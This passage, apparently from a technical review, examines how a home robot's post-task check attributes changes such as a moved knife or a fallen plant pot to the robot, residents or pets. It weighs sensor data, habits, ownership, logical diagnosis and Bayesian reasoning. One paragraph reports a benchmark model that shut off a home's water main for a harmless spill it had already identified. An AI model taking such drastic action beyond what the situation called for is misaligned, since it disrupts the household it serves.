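*DynaPix* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) showed models the beginning of a simulated scene with moving objects and asked them to pick the correct later image out of four. When the question identified the moment by a collision, the best model was right 71.1% of the time. When the question specified only the time, such as two seconds later, the best score was 27.3%, and guessing would give 25%. In a small comparison, people got 83.3% of the timed questions right. Extra training on the simulator's account of each scene helped at one second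 but not at longer intervals. The study tested only open models, so the strongest commercial ones may do better. Colliding blocks also differ greatly from melting ice, but predicting what something will look like after 32 minutes is still a timed question.

Attribution also requires imagining the scene without one of its causes. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated videos. Models did follow the motion, since three of five lost 14 to 15 points when they saw only the last frame. But on questions about what would have happened under different circumstances, eight of eleven models scored within 6 points of the baseline. None reliably noticed when a video broke the rules of its own simulated world. A robot would need a similar ability to notice that a half-litre puddle is too large to have come from the small ice pack beside it.

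The models may also get some answers right for the wrong reason. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 112 models could tell if a physical quantity had stayed the same after a change in the scene. Overall performance was near chance, and models that did better when the quantity had stayed the same did worse when it had changed. The models seemed to rely on a general expectation that quantities stay the same, and adding the actual images made them less accurate. A model that relies on this expectation could miss that a puddle is too large to have come from its supposed source.

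An older test, *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested whether models could tell if a clip was running forwards or backwards, and most scored near chance. Even the best model was far behind people on irreversible processes such as diffusion, which people recognise almost instantly.

*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests video-generating models on a task closer to comparing two scans. It uses clips in which a camera films something changing, turns away while the change continues, and turns back. Ten models were given the first image and a description, and scored on whether the object was recognisable when the camera returned. The best score was 0.58 out of 1. One model scored a respectable 0.33 partly because it hardly moved the camera, so the object never left the picture. The score also doesn't measure whether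 the object changed by the right amount, such as how far ice had melted.

For now, it seems better to divide the work. A vision-language model can name the ice pack and the puddle and suggest which processes might connect them, similar to how the language model in ExoPredicator suggests conditions. A formula or a simulator can then calculate the amounts, and the log can show who started the process.

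A robot can correctly identify what caused a change and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *HomeLoop*, the same leak alarm can come from a burst hose, a tipped watering can or a faulty sensor. A tipped watering can releases a few litres at most and then stops, so there is no ongoing process to interrupt. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six models, photographed the tipped can but still shut off the water main. It handled the spill correctly only when ElMallah and colleagues removed its access to the valve.

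## How can changes made by people and pets be recognised?

People and pets don't keep action logs, so a check has to use other evidence to recognise their changes: recordings of the act, sensors around the home, the household's habits, who owns the object, and what people say when the robot asks.

A recording is the best evidence that a person or pet changed something. If a frame from 14:14 shows the resident carrying a knife to the table, it explains how the knife got there. But a robot loading a dishwasher has its cameras pointed at the dishwasher and can miss what happens behind it. A fixed camera covers more of the room, and the software for some home cameras now describes what they record. Google's *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* gives the example of a clip labelled "the dog is digging in the garden", where older software would have reported only an animal.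 Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists breaking glass, thuds, footsteps and barking among the sounds its software can describe. An alert for breaking glass would show when something broke in the kitchen even if the camera was facing the wrong way, but not whether the robot or a cat broke it.

These descriptions can misidentify who or what made a change. *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, a review of the same system, reports Google's admission that it can confuse a dog with a cat or a deer, and that corrections help only sometimes. Residents will recognise a report of a deer as a mistake, but in a home with a cat and a dog, a mix-up between the two could easily go unnoticed.

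### Which resident opened the drawer?

Many homes have simpler sensors instead: motion detectors, contact switches on doors and drawers, pressure mats on chairs, and smart plugs that measure power. They register that something happened but not who did it. Researchers call the problem of matching their events to people data association, and Chen, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning*, give it a precise definition. A sensor event e consists of a time, a sensor and the change it registered, such as a door switching to "open". If U is the set of people who have been in the home, the task is to find a mapping

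M: eₜ ↦ Uₜ, where Uₜ ⊆ U

Each event can belong to one resident, several or none. If Alice and Bob leave by the front door together, the door event belongs to both. An event that belongs to nobody counts as noise, for example when a sensor fails or a light sensor responds to the sunset.

The method goes through the events in order and assigns each one to the person or people who fit best, given the recent events already assigned to each resident. It learns to imitate the labels in recordings where annotators marked who did what. Keeping a history for every resident matters because someone who is asleep sets off no sensors but can still be ruled out as the person in the kitchen.

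Chen and colleagues built two versions. One is a small neural network that gives each resident a separate probability and selects everyone above 0.5. The other is a four-billion-parameter language model that also receives a written description of the floor plan, the sensors and some physical constraints (for example, nobody can sit on two chairs at once).

The network can also delay its decisions. At the start of one recording, it calculated a probability of 0.865 that Alice had set off a motion sensor and 0.507 that Bob had (the names stand in for codes in the dataset). That makes "both" slightly more likely than "Alice alone", at 0.438 to 0.426. A version that immediately recorded "both" as the answer then treated Bob as being with Alice, and four events later it wrongly attributed a movement in a distant part of the home to her. A version that kept several possible histories open correctly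 attributed that movement to Bob, with a probability of 0.875. A post-task check can always delay its decisions in this way because it runs after the events.

The table gives the accuracy of both versions when they decide immediately, beside a trivial rule that assigns every event to a single resident.

| Dataset | Recordings | One resident for everything | Small network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
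| CASAS | 26 sessions, two people, 37 sensors | 0.580 | 0.757 | 0.761, without the description of the home |
| MARBLE | 76 sessions, one to four people, 16 sensors | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.824 |
| MuRAL | 21 sessions, two to four people, 23 sensors | 0.551 | 0.728 | 0.773 |

The trivial rule does well on MARBLE because many of its sessions have only one person. MuRAL is closest to ordinary life, since its participants followed no script and came and went. The test is also easier than it looks, because it scores 16 events at a time and the labels start afresh in each stretch, so swapping Alice and Bob in one stretch doesn't cause errors in later ones. Over stretches of 128 events, the small network's accuracy on MuRAL falls to 0.457.

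Accuracy is lowest for events that several people caused together. The small network identified the people correctly in 35% of these events on CASAS, and both versions did so in about 41% on MuRAL. Nearly all the errors came from naming too few people. A check that made the same error would tend to report one cause where there were two.

In one error on MuRAL, the language model confused two residents after one of them put a bag on the couch and walked to the bathroom. The couch sensor has a built-in delay, so it switched off only as the bathroom sensor switched on. The model apparently treated one second as too short for anyone to cover the distance, so it attributed the bathroom visit to the other resident, and it kept the two mixed up for almost all of the next eight minutes. In two of eight test sessions on CASAS, the network merged two people who were preparing dinner in the kitchen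 and attributed more than five minutes of one person's activity to the other.

### Adding the robot and the cat

The candidates in all three datasets are people. A robot that opens a cutlery drawer sets off the drawer's switch just as a person does, and a model that can attribute events only to residents will probably attribute the robot's action to whichever resident seems nearest.

The robot is fairly easy to add as a candidate. If its log includes its position and contacts, the check can use the log to work out which sensors the robot could have set off and when, instead of inferring its movements from the sensor data. The maker would still have to find out which sensors respond to the robot. A drawer switch will, but infrared motion detectors are designed to respond to warm bodies, and a robot may not be warm enough. Driving it past each detector in an empty home would show which ones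 it sets off.

Changes made by a cat are harder to recognise than those made by a person. *SALON*, a paper on sensing in ordinary homes, warns that body heat from pets can make infrared motion detectors operate incorrectly. *Potential of Ambient Sensor Systems for Early Detection of Health Problems* excludes older people who live with larger animals such as big dogs, because its system couldn't tell the animals' movements from their owners'. In a home with pets, an event from the kitchen's motion detector at 14:19 therefore shows that something warm was there, but not necessarily a resident.

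Treating the cat as noise is unlikely to work. When Chen and colleagues added random false events to the CASAS recordings at a rate of 5%, the small network left only a third of them unassigned. At 10%, it left about half unassigned, but it also discarded 11% of the real events, and its accuracy fell from 0.757 to 0.581. Unlike these random events, a cat's events follow a believable path from room to room, as a person's do.

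To include the cat properly, the model would need training recordings with the cat's events labelled and a separate list of what the cat can do. A cat can set off a motion detector or jump on a counter but will hardly ever open a fridge. Chen and colleagues consider labelling even people's events in everyday homes too expensive to be practical. A tag on the cat's collar might provide much of the same information more cheaply.

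If a post-task check only has to determine whether the robot made a change, confusing Alice with Bob does no harm, though it could in the health monitoring that Chen and colleagues had in mind.

### Habits, and what an illness does to them

Habits help explain a change when nobody saw it happen and no sensor covers the object. If a resident has a snack at the table most afternoons, a knife on the table at 14:32 is unremarkable. But a check based on habits can wrongly treat any departure from them as evidence that the robot made the change.

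*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) tests how well a robot's knowledge of a household survives a change in routine. The paper is about finding objects, and only the residents move anything, so the results bear on attribution indirectly. The simulated homes have two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects. The residents follow their normal routines for 13 days. On days 14 to 23, one resident is ill and stays at home, and a glass that would usually be in the kitchen is more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. Normal routines then resume. In a longer version, the same resident is ill again on days 32 to 41.

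The robot has to find objects by looking in up to three rooms, and nobody tells it about the illness. Wang and Srivastava compared several kinds of memory. Under a simple rule, the robot lists every room where it has seen an object and tries the most recent first. In other methods, a language model writes notes about the household each night, reads the full history of sightings, or does both.

| Memory | First room correct |
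|---|---|
| Full history and notes | 85.6% |
| Full history only | 85.2% |
| Rule: most recent room first | 82.1% |
| Notes only (two designs) | 77.0% and 76.0% |

These averages don't show how much accuracy fell when the routine changed. For the objects that the illness affected, the rule was right about 82% of the time in the last few normal days, 34% on the first day of the illness and 42% on the first day after the resident recovered. The accuracy of the methods that read the full history also fell to about 35% when the illness began. On a day like that, a check that relied on habit would find objects in unfamiliar places all over the home, and might well attribute the changes to the robot if it had no better candidate.

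When the illness came back, the memories that had kept their sightings lost less accuracy than they had the first time. The rule's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points instead of 59, while the two designs with only notes fell about as far as before. This part of the study covers just three households, so it shows a tendency at most. The content of the notes may explain the difference. After the first illness, the various methods held 426 notes that placed an object where it had gone while the resident was ill. Most gave a time of day or "always" as the condition, and none mentioned illness.

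A household robot also moves things itself, which creates a problem the simulation leaves out. If the robot clears mugs into the dishwasher every day and then counts the dishwasher as a place where mugs usually go, it may mistake its own work for the residents' habit. The record of sightings needs to show which moves the robot made.

### Whose object is it?

Ownership seems a natural clue. If Bob's mug has moved, perhaps Bob moved it. *COOL*, the project that stores interactions as a person, an action and an object, also uses them to infer who owns what. For each person and object, it gathers every recorded interaction between them, with its place and time. A language model then classifies the object as belonging to that person, shared, or of unknown ownership. Drinking from a mug is stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and standing near it is weak evidence.

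On a made-up log of a day in an office, the system answered every ownership question correctly, but only 33% of them without access to the interactions. On three hours of sitcom footage, where it had to recognise the people and objects itself, it scored 84%. When the researchers swapped the people's identities in half of the observations, its score dropped to 50%.

Even a correct answer about who owns an object is weak evidence about who moved it. People tidy up each other's things, and a household's knives usually belong to everyone. In one of *COOL*'s tests with a real robot, an object turns up somewhere new, and the robot has to update its location while leaving the owner unchanged. It succeeded in nine of ten runs. Because the system assumes that moving an object doesn't change its owner, it can't also use ownership to tell who moved the object.

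The interactions behind the verdict are much more useful than the verdict itself. A record of Bob picking up the mug at 14:13 is close to an eyewitness account, whether the mug is his or Alice's. The summary leaves out details that would help explain a change, as with the sightings in Wang and Srivastava's homes, so the check should search the original records.

### The knife on the table

At 13:58 the knife lay on the counter, and at 14:32 it was on the table. The robot's task was to clear the counter, so it may well have moved the knife. But suppose its log contains no command to pick up the knife, either from its software or from a remote operator, and its finger sensors registered no load beyond what the mug and other dishes explain. A passing elbow could slide the knife along the counter but couldn't move it to the table. That takes a firm grip, which the finger sensors record well.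 The cat could at most push the knife onto the floor.

The remaining possibility is that a person moved the knife. The motion detector places someone at the sink from 14:13 to 14:15, which fits if the robot's camera recorded the knife on the counter at 14:12 and a bare counter at 14:16. If the detector had recorded nobody, that would have been weaker evidence, because someone can fetch a knife before the sensor is able to report again. *Positional Encoding-based Resident Identification in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2023) explains that ordinary motion sensors can't report a second event for a set period, such as 20 seconds, so someone can pass one and come back without a new entry.

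If Alice and Bob both live there, the check can report that a resident probably moved the knife, because which of them did it makes no difference to the change list. Alice might be more likely, since she eats at the table most afternoons, but Bob may be at home with a cold.

Should the robot ask? Let p be the chance that its best guess is wrong, q the chance that an answer would correct the mistake, L the cost of leaving the mistake in place, and c the cost of interrupting someone. A question is worth asking when

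p × q × L > c

Suppose that an interruption takes one minute of the resident's time, and that a wrong entry about the knife would waste ten minutes, because a robot that leaves knives in odd places would go unnoticed for longer. With the evidence above, p might be 0.05. If q is 0.8, asking saves 0.4 minutes on average but takes one, so the robot shouldn't ask. If the finger sensors had failed and the camera had recorded nothing, p might be 0.3. Asking would then save 2.4 minutes on average and be worthwhile. All these figures are guesses, but they show why a robot shouldn't ask about all nine items on its list.

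The robot can also reduce c by waiting until the resident is free and asking about several items together. It can choose better questions too, such as "Do you still need the knife on the table?" instead of "Did you move the knife?", so that it learns whether to put the knife away.

A question about the household can be more useful than any question about an object. In eight runs, Wang and Srivastava told the language model in one sentence, the night before the illness began, that a resident was ill and staying at home. Each time, the model predicted where that resident's things would go. Across the eight runs, the robot faced 59 questions about those things the next day, and the answer to 47 of them was a room the model had named. In the best run, the prediction covered all 11 questions. But in three runs the model stopped using the illness as an explanation within three nights, while the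 resident was still in bed, and in four more it did so by night 28. In the most successful run, the model dropped the explanation after a single sighting of the resident in the office. A robot should store an answer as the resident gave it, with the date, where later updates can't rewrite it.

### When the answer is wrong

*COOL* suggests clarifying questions to ask when ownership is unclear but doesn't test any, and Wang and Srivastava gave their model only true information. Real answers will be less reliable. People put a knife down without thinking and honestly don't remember doing it. They may also have a reason to blame the robot falsely, as when a resident hopes its maker will pay for a scratched cupboard or a child has broken a glass.

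A check can treat a person's answer as a reading from a fallible sensor. Suppose 80% of people who moved a harmless object say so, and 5% of people who didn't move it say they did. A "yes" multiplies the odds that the person moved it by 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, and a "no" multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.2. For a broken glass, suppose only half of the people who broke it admit it, and 1% of people who didn't break it say they did. A confession multiplies the odds by 50, but a denial only roughly halves them. An admission that puts the speaker at a disadvantage deserves more weight than one that saves them money.

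The wording also matters, because a question like "I think you moved the knife, is that right?" encourages people to agree out of politeness. It is safer to ask what happened before revealing the check's result, for the same reason that the model comparing the scans shouldn't be given the robot's commands.

### What cats and dogs do to kitchens

Pets can't report what they changed, so the evidence has to come from what they are able to do and what they leave behind. The best-documented case is pets turning on stoves. The journalist Park Chan-kyong reported that Seoul's fire service blamed cats for 107 house fires between January 2019 and November 2021. The fires injured four people, and most are thought to have started when cats stepped on the touch-sensitive buttons of electric hobs. Asia Business Daily's *Frequent Vacant House Fires* describes an April 2021 re-enactment in which the fire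 service on the island of Jeju confirmed that cats and dogs can easily work the power and heat buttons with their paws.

Pets can also turn on gas cookers. The NZ Herald reports two fires within a week in Kent, England. A border collie jumped up for leftovers and turned on three gas rings, two of which lit, and a cat stepped on an ignition button and set fire to a towel.

The cat is therefore a realistic explanation for the lit burner in the kitchen, particularly if the hob has touch controls, but not necessarily a likely one. The Seoul figure covers only fires, so it doesn't show how often cats walk across a hob without switching anything on. A cat also has to reach the controls, so the check should cover whether there is a route up to them and whether anything along it has been disturbed.

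The fire service doesn't attend an overturned plant pot as it would a fire, so there is less evidence of the cause. Traces such as paw prints in the spilled soil, chewed leaves and hair on the windowsill therefore matter more, but none of them is conclusive. A cat may leave perfect prints when it comes to investigate a pot that the robot knocked over ten minutes earlier.

### The robot vacuum and the dog mess

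Sometimes an animal makes a mess and a robot spreads it much further. In 2016 a dog owner, Jesse Newton, wrote a widely shared Facebook post about a Roomba robot vacuum that had run over dog waste and spread it through the house. Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around* quotes a spokesman for the manufacturer, iRobot: "Quite honestly, we see this a lot." The same thing had happened to another owner five to ten times in two years.

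The dog produced the waste, and the robot spread it from one place to four rooms. As with the puddle from the ice pack, the cause depends on how the item in the check is worded. The dog alone caused "there is waste on the floor", but the dog and the robot both contributed to "there is waste in four rooms". A check that attributed dog waste only to the dog would miss the robot's responsibility for nearly all the cleaning up.

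The two contributions are easy to separate in this case. Smears that follow the path in the robot's log must come from its wheels or brushes, and the original deposit lies where the trail starts. Knowing that the two contributions overlapped in time doesn't make them easier to separate.

The spokesman advised owners not to schedule vacuuming in homes where a dog might leave a mess. iRobot later changed the robot, which was the part it could improve, although the dogs were still as much a cause. According to Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*, the company built a database of pet waste to train a new Roomba to recognise and avoid it, and Colin Angle, then its chief executive, spoke of making "many, many thousands" of Play-Doh models.

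### What watching costs

Every method above works better with more information about the people in the home, and that information can leak. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) describes a reported flaw that exposed live video, microphone audio and floor maps from thousands of robot vacuums. DJI has since sent out automatic patches.

Chen and colleagues recommend simple sensors as a way to protect privacy. But much of that protection comes from the sensors not recording who triggered them, which is the information data association tries to recover. One use proposed in the paper is counting an individual's visits to the bathroom at night. On MuRAL, data association reaches an accuracy of 0.773, compared with 0.551 for assigning everything to one person.

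Using people's habits to explain changes involves a similar trade-off with privacy. In Wang and Srivastava's homes, the memories that worked best kept every sighting, including which residents were in the room, and knowing that somebody was ill would have explained the most. *COOL* stores text and numerical descriptions of people's appearance instead of images, but these can still identify someone, so its developers obtained consent from everyone involved. In a home, a plumber or visiting friend is unlikely to have given consent.

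A post-task check needs far less data than these systems collect. It covers one room for 34 minutes, and usually only has to establish whether someone other than the robot was within reach of an object, not who it was. For the knife, the robot's own log supplied most of the evidence, and the camera frames needed to show only the counter. For the broken glass, a recording of the impact might be the only way to tell whether the robot or the cat broke it. It would be reasonable to save video around sudden events like that one, and to record only whether someone was in the kitchen for the rest of the task.

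## How are rival explanations weighed when nobody saw the change?

Nobody saw the plant pot fall. The robot's camera recorded it upright on the windowsill at 14:11 and on its side at 14:18, and the log records no contact with it. During those seven minutes the robot was working nearby, the cat was loose and a resident passed through the kitchen, so any of them could have knocked it over.

Researchers have two main ways to explain a change nobody saw. Logical diagnosis searches for unrecorded events that would explain why the room differs from the robot's record. Probabilistic inference assigns each possible cause a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in.

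### Reasoning backwards from the record

*Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog* (Balduccini and Gelfond, 2003) describes a software agent that operates a device and has to work out why the device malfunctions. The paper divides actions into those the agent performs and exogenous ones. Each entry in the agent's history is either hpd(A, T), meaning that action A happened at time T, or obs(F, T), meaning that the agent observed fact F at time T.

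In their example, the agent closes a switch. This should activate a relay, which closes a second switch and lights a bulb, but the bulb stays dark. The agent knows of two exogenous events that could explain this. The bulb may have broken, or a power surge may have damaged the relay, along with the bulb if nothing protected it.

The table shows the most important rules in slightly simplified notation. The arrow means "if", and a rule with nothing to the left of the arrow forbids whatever is on the right.

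| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| occurs(A, T) ← hpd(A, T) | Every recorded action really occurred |
| holds(F, T+1) ← holds(F, T), not holds(¬F, T+1) | Facts stay as they are unless something changes them |
| ← obs(F, T), not holds(F, T) | An observation must not contradict what the model predicts |
| {occurs(A, T) : exogenous(A)} ← 0 ≤ T < now | The program may assume any exogenous actions at any earlier time |

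The program first runs without the last rule. If it finds a contradiction, the history must be missing at least one event. It then adds the last rule and searches for sets of assumed events that remove the contradiction. With a protected bulb, there are three: the bulb broke, a surge damaged the relay, or both.

The agent then inspects the parts that should be faulty under an explanation and drops the explanation if they are sound. An explanation that passes this test can still be wrong. In one version of the example, the agent finds a broken bulb and has it repaired, but it still doesn't light, so there must have been a surge. A household robot could similarly stand the pot up again. If the pot slowly tips over by itself, the windowsill probably slopes.

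For the pot, the history contains the two observations and the robot's logged actions at the dishwasher. None of those actions topples a pot, so the model predicts that the pot is upright, which contradicts the observation at 14:18. If the exogenous events include both a cat knocking the pot over and a person knocking it over, the program returns three explanations: the cat, the person, or both.

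### Why the robot is missing from the answers

This program allows only exogenous actions in its explanations, so it excludes the robot whatever the evidence. It could never produce the explanation that the robot's elbow hit the pot and the collision was not logged. A check that worked this way would wrongly rule out the robot as the cause of every accident it failed to record.

Balduccini and Gelfond assume that the agent observes correctly and remembers what it did, which is reasonable for an agent that closes a switch on purpose. They leave open whether their methods can work where actions and observations are very uncertain. A robot whose sensors can miss a light touch faces that kind of uncertainty.

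Trusting the log can also lead the program to blame the robot for a change someone else made. The program looks for unrecorded events only when the room doesn't match the log. If the log contains a command to move a knife to the table, and the knife is there, the program doesn't search, even if the gripper closed on nothing and a resident carried the knife over.

Colaco and Sridharan (2015), in *Mixed Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning for Planning and Explanation Generation in Robotics*, adapted the method for a robot waiter. They added a rule that marks which events the robot has only supposed:

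expl(A, T) ← exogenous(A), occurs(A, T), not hpd(A, T)

An exogenous action gets the label "expl" if the program assumes that it occurred but the history has no matching record. A post-task check should keep this distinction. Otherwise, "the cat knocked the pot over" could appear in a report with no indication of whether a camera recorded the event or the program assumed it to make the story consistent.

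In one example, the robot has to take a dish back to the kitchen but doesn't know that somebody has locked the door. It tries to open the door, observes that the door is still closed, infers that somebody locked it, and asks a person for help. The inference is correct, but the robot could not have considered another explanation, since a lock is the only thing in its model that can stop a door from opening. If its hand had slipped off the handle, the robot would have made the same observation and reported a locked door.

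Gomez, Sridharan and Riley (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration*, rely less on the log being correct. Their history separates actions the robot attempted from actions that happened, and the robot uses its observations to decide whether an attempt succeeded. This would help with the knife but not with the pot, because the robot never attempted to knock the pot over and so the log has no attempt to check.

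The simplest fix is to add "the robot knocks the pot without logging it" to the events that the program may assume. The program has to treat this like an exogenous event, even though the robot would be the cause, because the log can't show whether it happened.

### Few events or likely events

If the robot, the cat and the person could each have caused the change, there are seven possible explanations, one for each combination of one or more of them. Balduccini and Gelfond suggest several ways to shorten a list of explanations. The program can ignore events that are irrelevant to the observation, consider only recent events, or limit how many events an explanation may contain. Colaco and Sridharan's program can return either every explanation or only a minimal one.

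Preferring explanations with fewer events is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't account for how likely each event is. Suppose the check also has to explain the chair that shifted by 10 cm. A small earthquake would explain both the chair and the pot with one event, while the alternative needs two: a cat at the windowsill and a resident pulling out the chair. If the earthquake has a chance of 1 in 10,000, the cat 3% and the resident 20%, the two ordinary events together are 60 times as likely as the earthquake.

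Gomez and colleagues add a different kind of preference, for explanations in which nothing moved. If their robot finds a book in the kitchen, it first considers that this book may never have been in the library, where books usually are. It supposes that somebody moved the book only if that doesn't explain the observation. It makes sense for a post-task check to start the same way, by testing whether anything changed at all, because detectors produce many false changes.

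A developer can also assign a penalty to each event. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022), a survey of this family of programs, describes statements that make the solver minimize a weighted sum. If each event's penalty is the negative logarithm of its probability, the explanation with the lowest total penalty is roughly the most probable one, provided the events are independent. With the chances used below, the penalties are 3.5 for the cat, 3.9 for the robot and 4.6 for the person, so the solver would choose the cat. It would also choose the cat if the robot's penalty were 20, so a resident who reads only "the cat did it" couldn't tell whether the cat was slightly or overwhelmingly more likely than the robot.

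Some rankings don't depend on the evidence at all, which is worse than being narrow. *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* (Pineda, Hernández and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates a home robot, Golem-III, that fetches food and drink. It noticed a Coke on the wrong shelf and told its user that "your child" had probably put it there. Its knowledge base had two rules about misplaced objects, one for a child and one for a partner, and the child's rule came first. The robot had no evidence about who had moved the Coke, and the rules didn't cover the robot itself, although it handles drinks.

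### Putting numbers on the plant pot

Bayes' rule starts with how likely each cause was before the evidence and multiplies this by how well the cause predicts the evidence:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all causes)

Suppose that in a seven-minute interval like this one, the robot has a 0.02 chance of knocking over the pot, a person 0.01, the cat 0.03 and some unknown cause 0.005. These rates are invented and far too high for a real home, since they imply that the pot falls over several times a day. Only their ratios affect the answer, so dividing all four by a hundred would leave each cause's share of the probability unchanged.

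Suppose a pot was knocked over and the robot's log shows no contact. If the robot knocked it over, assume the log would miss the contact 20% of the time. If something else did, the log would show no contact 98% of the time, because the sensors occasionally register a touch that never happened.

| Cause | Rate | Chance of no entry | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.0040 | 8% |
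| Person | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0098 | 20% |
| Cat | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.0294 | 61% |
| Unknown | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.0049 | 10% |

Before anyone looked at the log, the robot's share was 31%. The empty log lowers it to 8%, which makes the cat the leading suspect by a wide margin. But if the robot misses 80% of such contacts, the product for the robot is 0.016, its share is about 27%, and the cat's share falls to 49%.

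For some robots, 80% may be too low. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine vision-language models that controlled a simulated human body using only camera images and a text history. In one run, the body's arm knocked over a chair that had been in plain view a few frames earlier, and the model never registered the contact. The legs and feet collided with something in 28% to 45% of steps. If a robot's log consisted of such a model's own account of what it did, an empty log would be almost no evidence that the robot had changed nothing.

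A logged contact, by contrast, is strong evidence even from a poor sensor, because false entries are rare. If the log had contained a contact at the windowsill, the probability that the robot made the change would be 95% with the better sensor and 82% with the worse one.

The empty log doesn't help to distinguish between the other explanations. The cat was three times as likely as the person before the evidence and still is, because an empty log is equally likely in either case. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) proves a similar result for a robot trying to move a stuck part. The part may be jammed, or an unseen mechanism may be holding it. Pulling harder fails in both cases, so no number of attempts changes the odds between them.

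Telling the cat from the person requires evidence that one of them would be more likely to leave. Suppose there are paw prints in the spilled soil. The chance of finding prints might be 60% if the cat knocked over the pot and 20% otherwise, since cats also investigate pots that others have knocked over. Multiplying each explanation's product by the matching chance raises the cat's share to 83% and lowers the robot's to 4%.

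Multiplying in this way is safe only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten photographs of the same paw prints should count as one piece.

### More than one cause

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the four causes knocked over the pot. This assumption introduces little error if the causes act independently. The chance that two of them would act in the same interval is about 0.0014, compared with 0.065 for the four single causes together. With realistic rates, that chance would be even smaller.

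Causes in a kitchen often aren't independent, though. Suppose that when the cat knocks over the pot, a third of the time it's because the robot's motor startled it. The cat's 61% then divides into 41% for the cat alone and 20% for the cat and the robot together. The probability that the robot contributed rises from 8% to 29%, without any new evidence. A check meant to report contributing causes should therefore list "the robot startled the cat" as a separate explanation.

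The logical method handles combinations of events more naturally, since an explanation can contain several events from the start. An explanation can also include the robot's recorded actions, for example that the robot moved the pot to the edge at 14:05 and the cat then knocked it off. One reasonable approach is to use the rules to list the possible explanations and Bayes' rule to weigh them.

### When none of the suspects fits

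Leaving out the share for an unknown cause can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose that, as far as the sensors show, the cat was shut in the bedroom and the person had gone out, and that this evidence reduces the products for both to a hundredth of their earlier values. If the only possible causes considered are the robot, the person and the cat, the robot's share rises to 91%, even though no new evidence points to it. With an unknown cause included, the robot's share is 43% and the unknown cause has the largest share, at 53%.

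Nobody can say how well an unknown cause predicts the evidence. The 98% in the table and the rate of 0.005 are both assumed for convenience. A check could estimate the rate from past cases by counting how often an unexplained change turned out to have a cause that wasn't on its list, such as a draught or a sloping windowsill.

A large share for the unknown cause is also a reason to look again. In *Open-World Law-to-Action*, the chance of a hidden mechanism starts at about 20% and rises to 37% after the first failed attempt. The robot takes another look when

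P(unseen) > c ÷ (ρ × s)

Here c is the penalty for looking, ρ is the chance that the look reveals the mechanism, and s is the chance that the robot then succeeds. The same rule works for the pot if success means identifying the right cause. Suppose the penalty for a closer look at the windowsill is a tenth of the value of the right answer, the look has a 50% chance of revealing the hidden cause, and the check then identifies it correctly 90% of the time. The threshold is 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9), or about 22%, so a look is justified at 53% but not at the original 10%.

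The check should store the shares as they are. Colaco and Sridharan's robot also uses Bayes' rule, to estimate where things such as dishes are, and it passes any belief above a threshold such as 0.85 to the logic program as a certain fact. That is practical for a robot waiter, which will soon detect if the dish isn't there. A check that did the same with causes could record an 85% probable cause as certain, and no later event would correct it.

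Language models need prompting to answer "unknown". The instructions for Shi and colleagues' image-comparing model ask for specific visual evidence for each moved object and allow "unknown" as its destination. A check on what caused a change could also require specific evidence and allow "unknown". Allowing that answer may not be enough, because Du and Chen's models always named a culprit even when they could have answered "NONE".

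### A map that is updated without culprits

Robots that keep maps of a home already combine much of the evidence that attribution needs. Olivastri, Pretto and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal 3D Scene Graph Updater for Shared and Dynamic Environments*, present a system called MM-3DSGU. Its map is a scene graph, which lists the rooms and the objects in them. The system learns about changes from four sources:

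- People describe what they did, as in "I moved the cup from the kitchen to the table in the living room".
- The robot's own tasks involve picking things up and putting them down.
- The camera may fail to find an expected object or find one that the map doesn't contain.
- Time makes old sightings less reliable.

For the last of these, the system estimates the chance that an object is still where the robot last saw it:

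p = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(λ(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the time of the last sighting and λ is the decay rate, which is higher for things that people use often. The chance that an object is still in place is 1 at the last sighting and falls to a half after about 1.1 ÷ λ. As an illustration, if a mug has a λ of 0.5 per hour, the chance is 86% after 34 minutes and 50% after 2.2 hours. If the plant pot has a λ of 0.001 per hour, it takes about 46 days to reach 50%. In the system, GPT-4 chooses λ for each type of object from a set of values that Olivastri and colleagues tuned to their own expectations.

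The formula measures how surprising a change is, which could help in choosing which items the check investigates. It can't show how likely each possible cause is, because it has one rate, λ, per object rather than one per cause. It is also meant for changes made by people, so a pot next to a cat's favourite seat would get the same λ as any other pot.

The system converts every reported change, whatever its source, into the same kind of record: the object, its old and new rooms, its position and size, a nearby object for reference, and whether it was added, moved or removed. The record has no field for the cause, which the robot doesn't need in order to find a mug. Using one format lets developers replace any of the four modules without changing the rest.

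But two of the update sources do identify the cause. When a resident reports having thrown out a towel, or the robot carries a mug to the bedroom, the system has information about who made the change but discards it. Adding a field for the source of each update would make such a map more useful for post-task checks, with little extra work.

The test of MM-3DSGU was small. In a simulated house with four rooms, the robot heard about the towel, moved the mug, and had to notice three other changes on the way. Over ten runs, it correctly updated the map for all of the additions and two-thirds of the removals and moves. Its main mistake was to record a television remote as removed when somebody had only moved it. Olivastri and colleagues didn't evaluate the time module, and the module for the robot's own actions couldn't fail because the simulated robot never dropped anything. The test therefore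 doesn't show what happens to the map when the log is wrong.

### Has anyone tested attribution itself?

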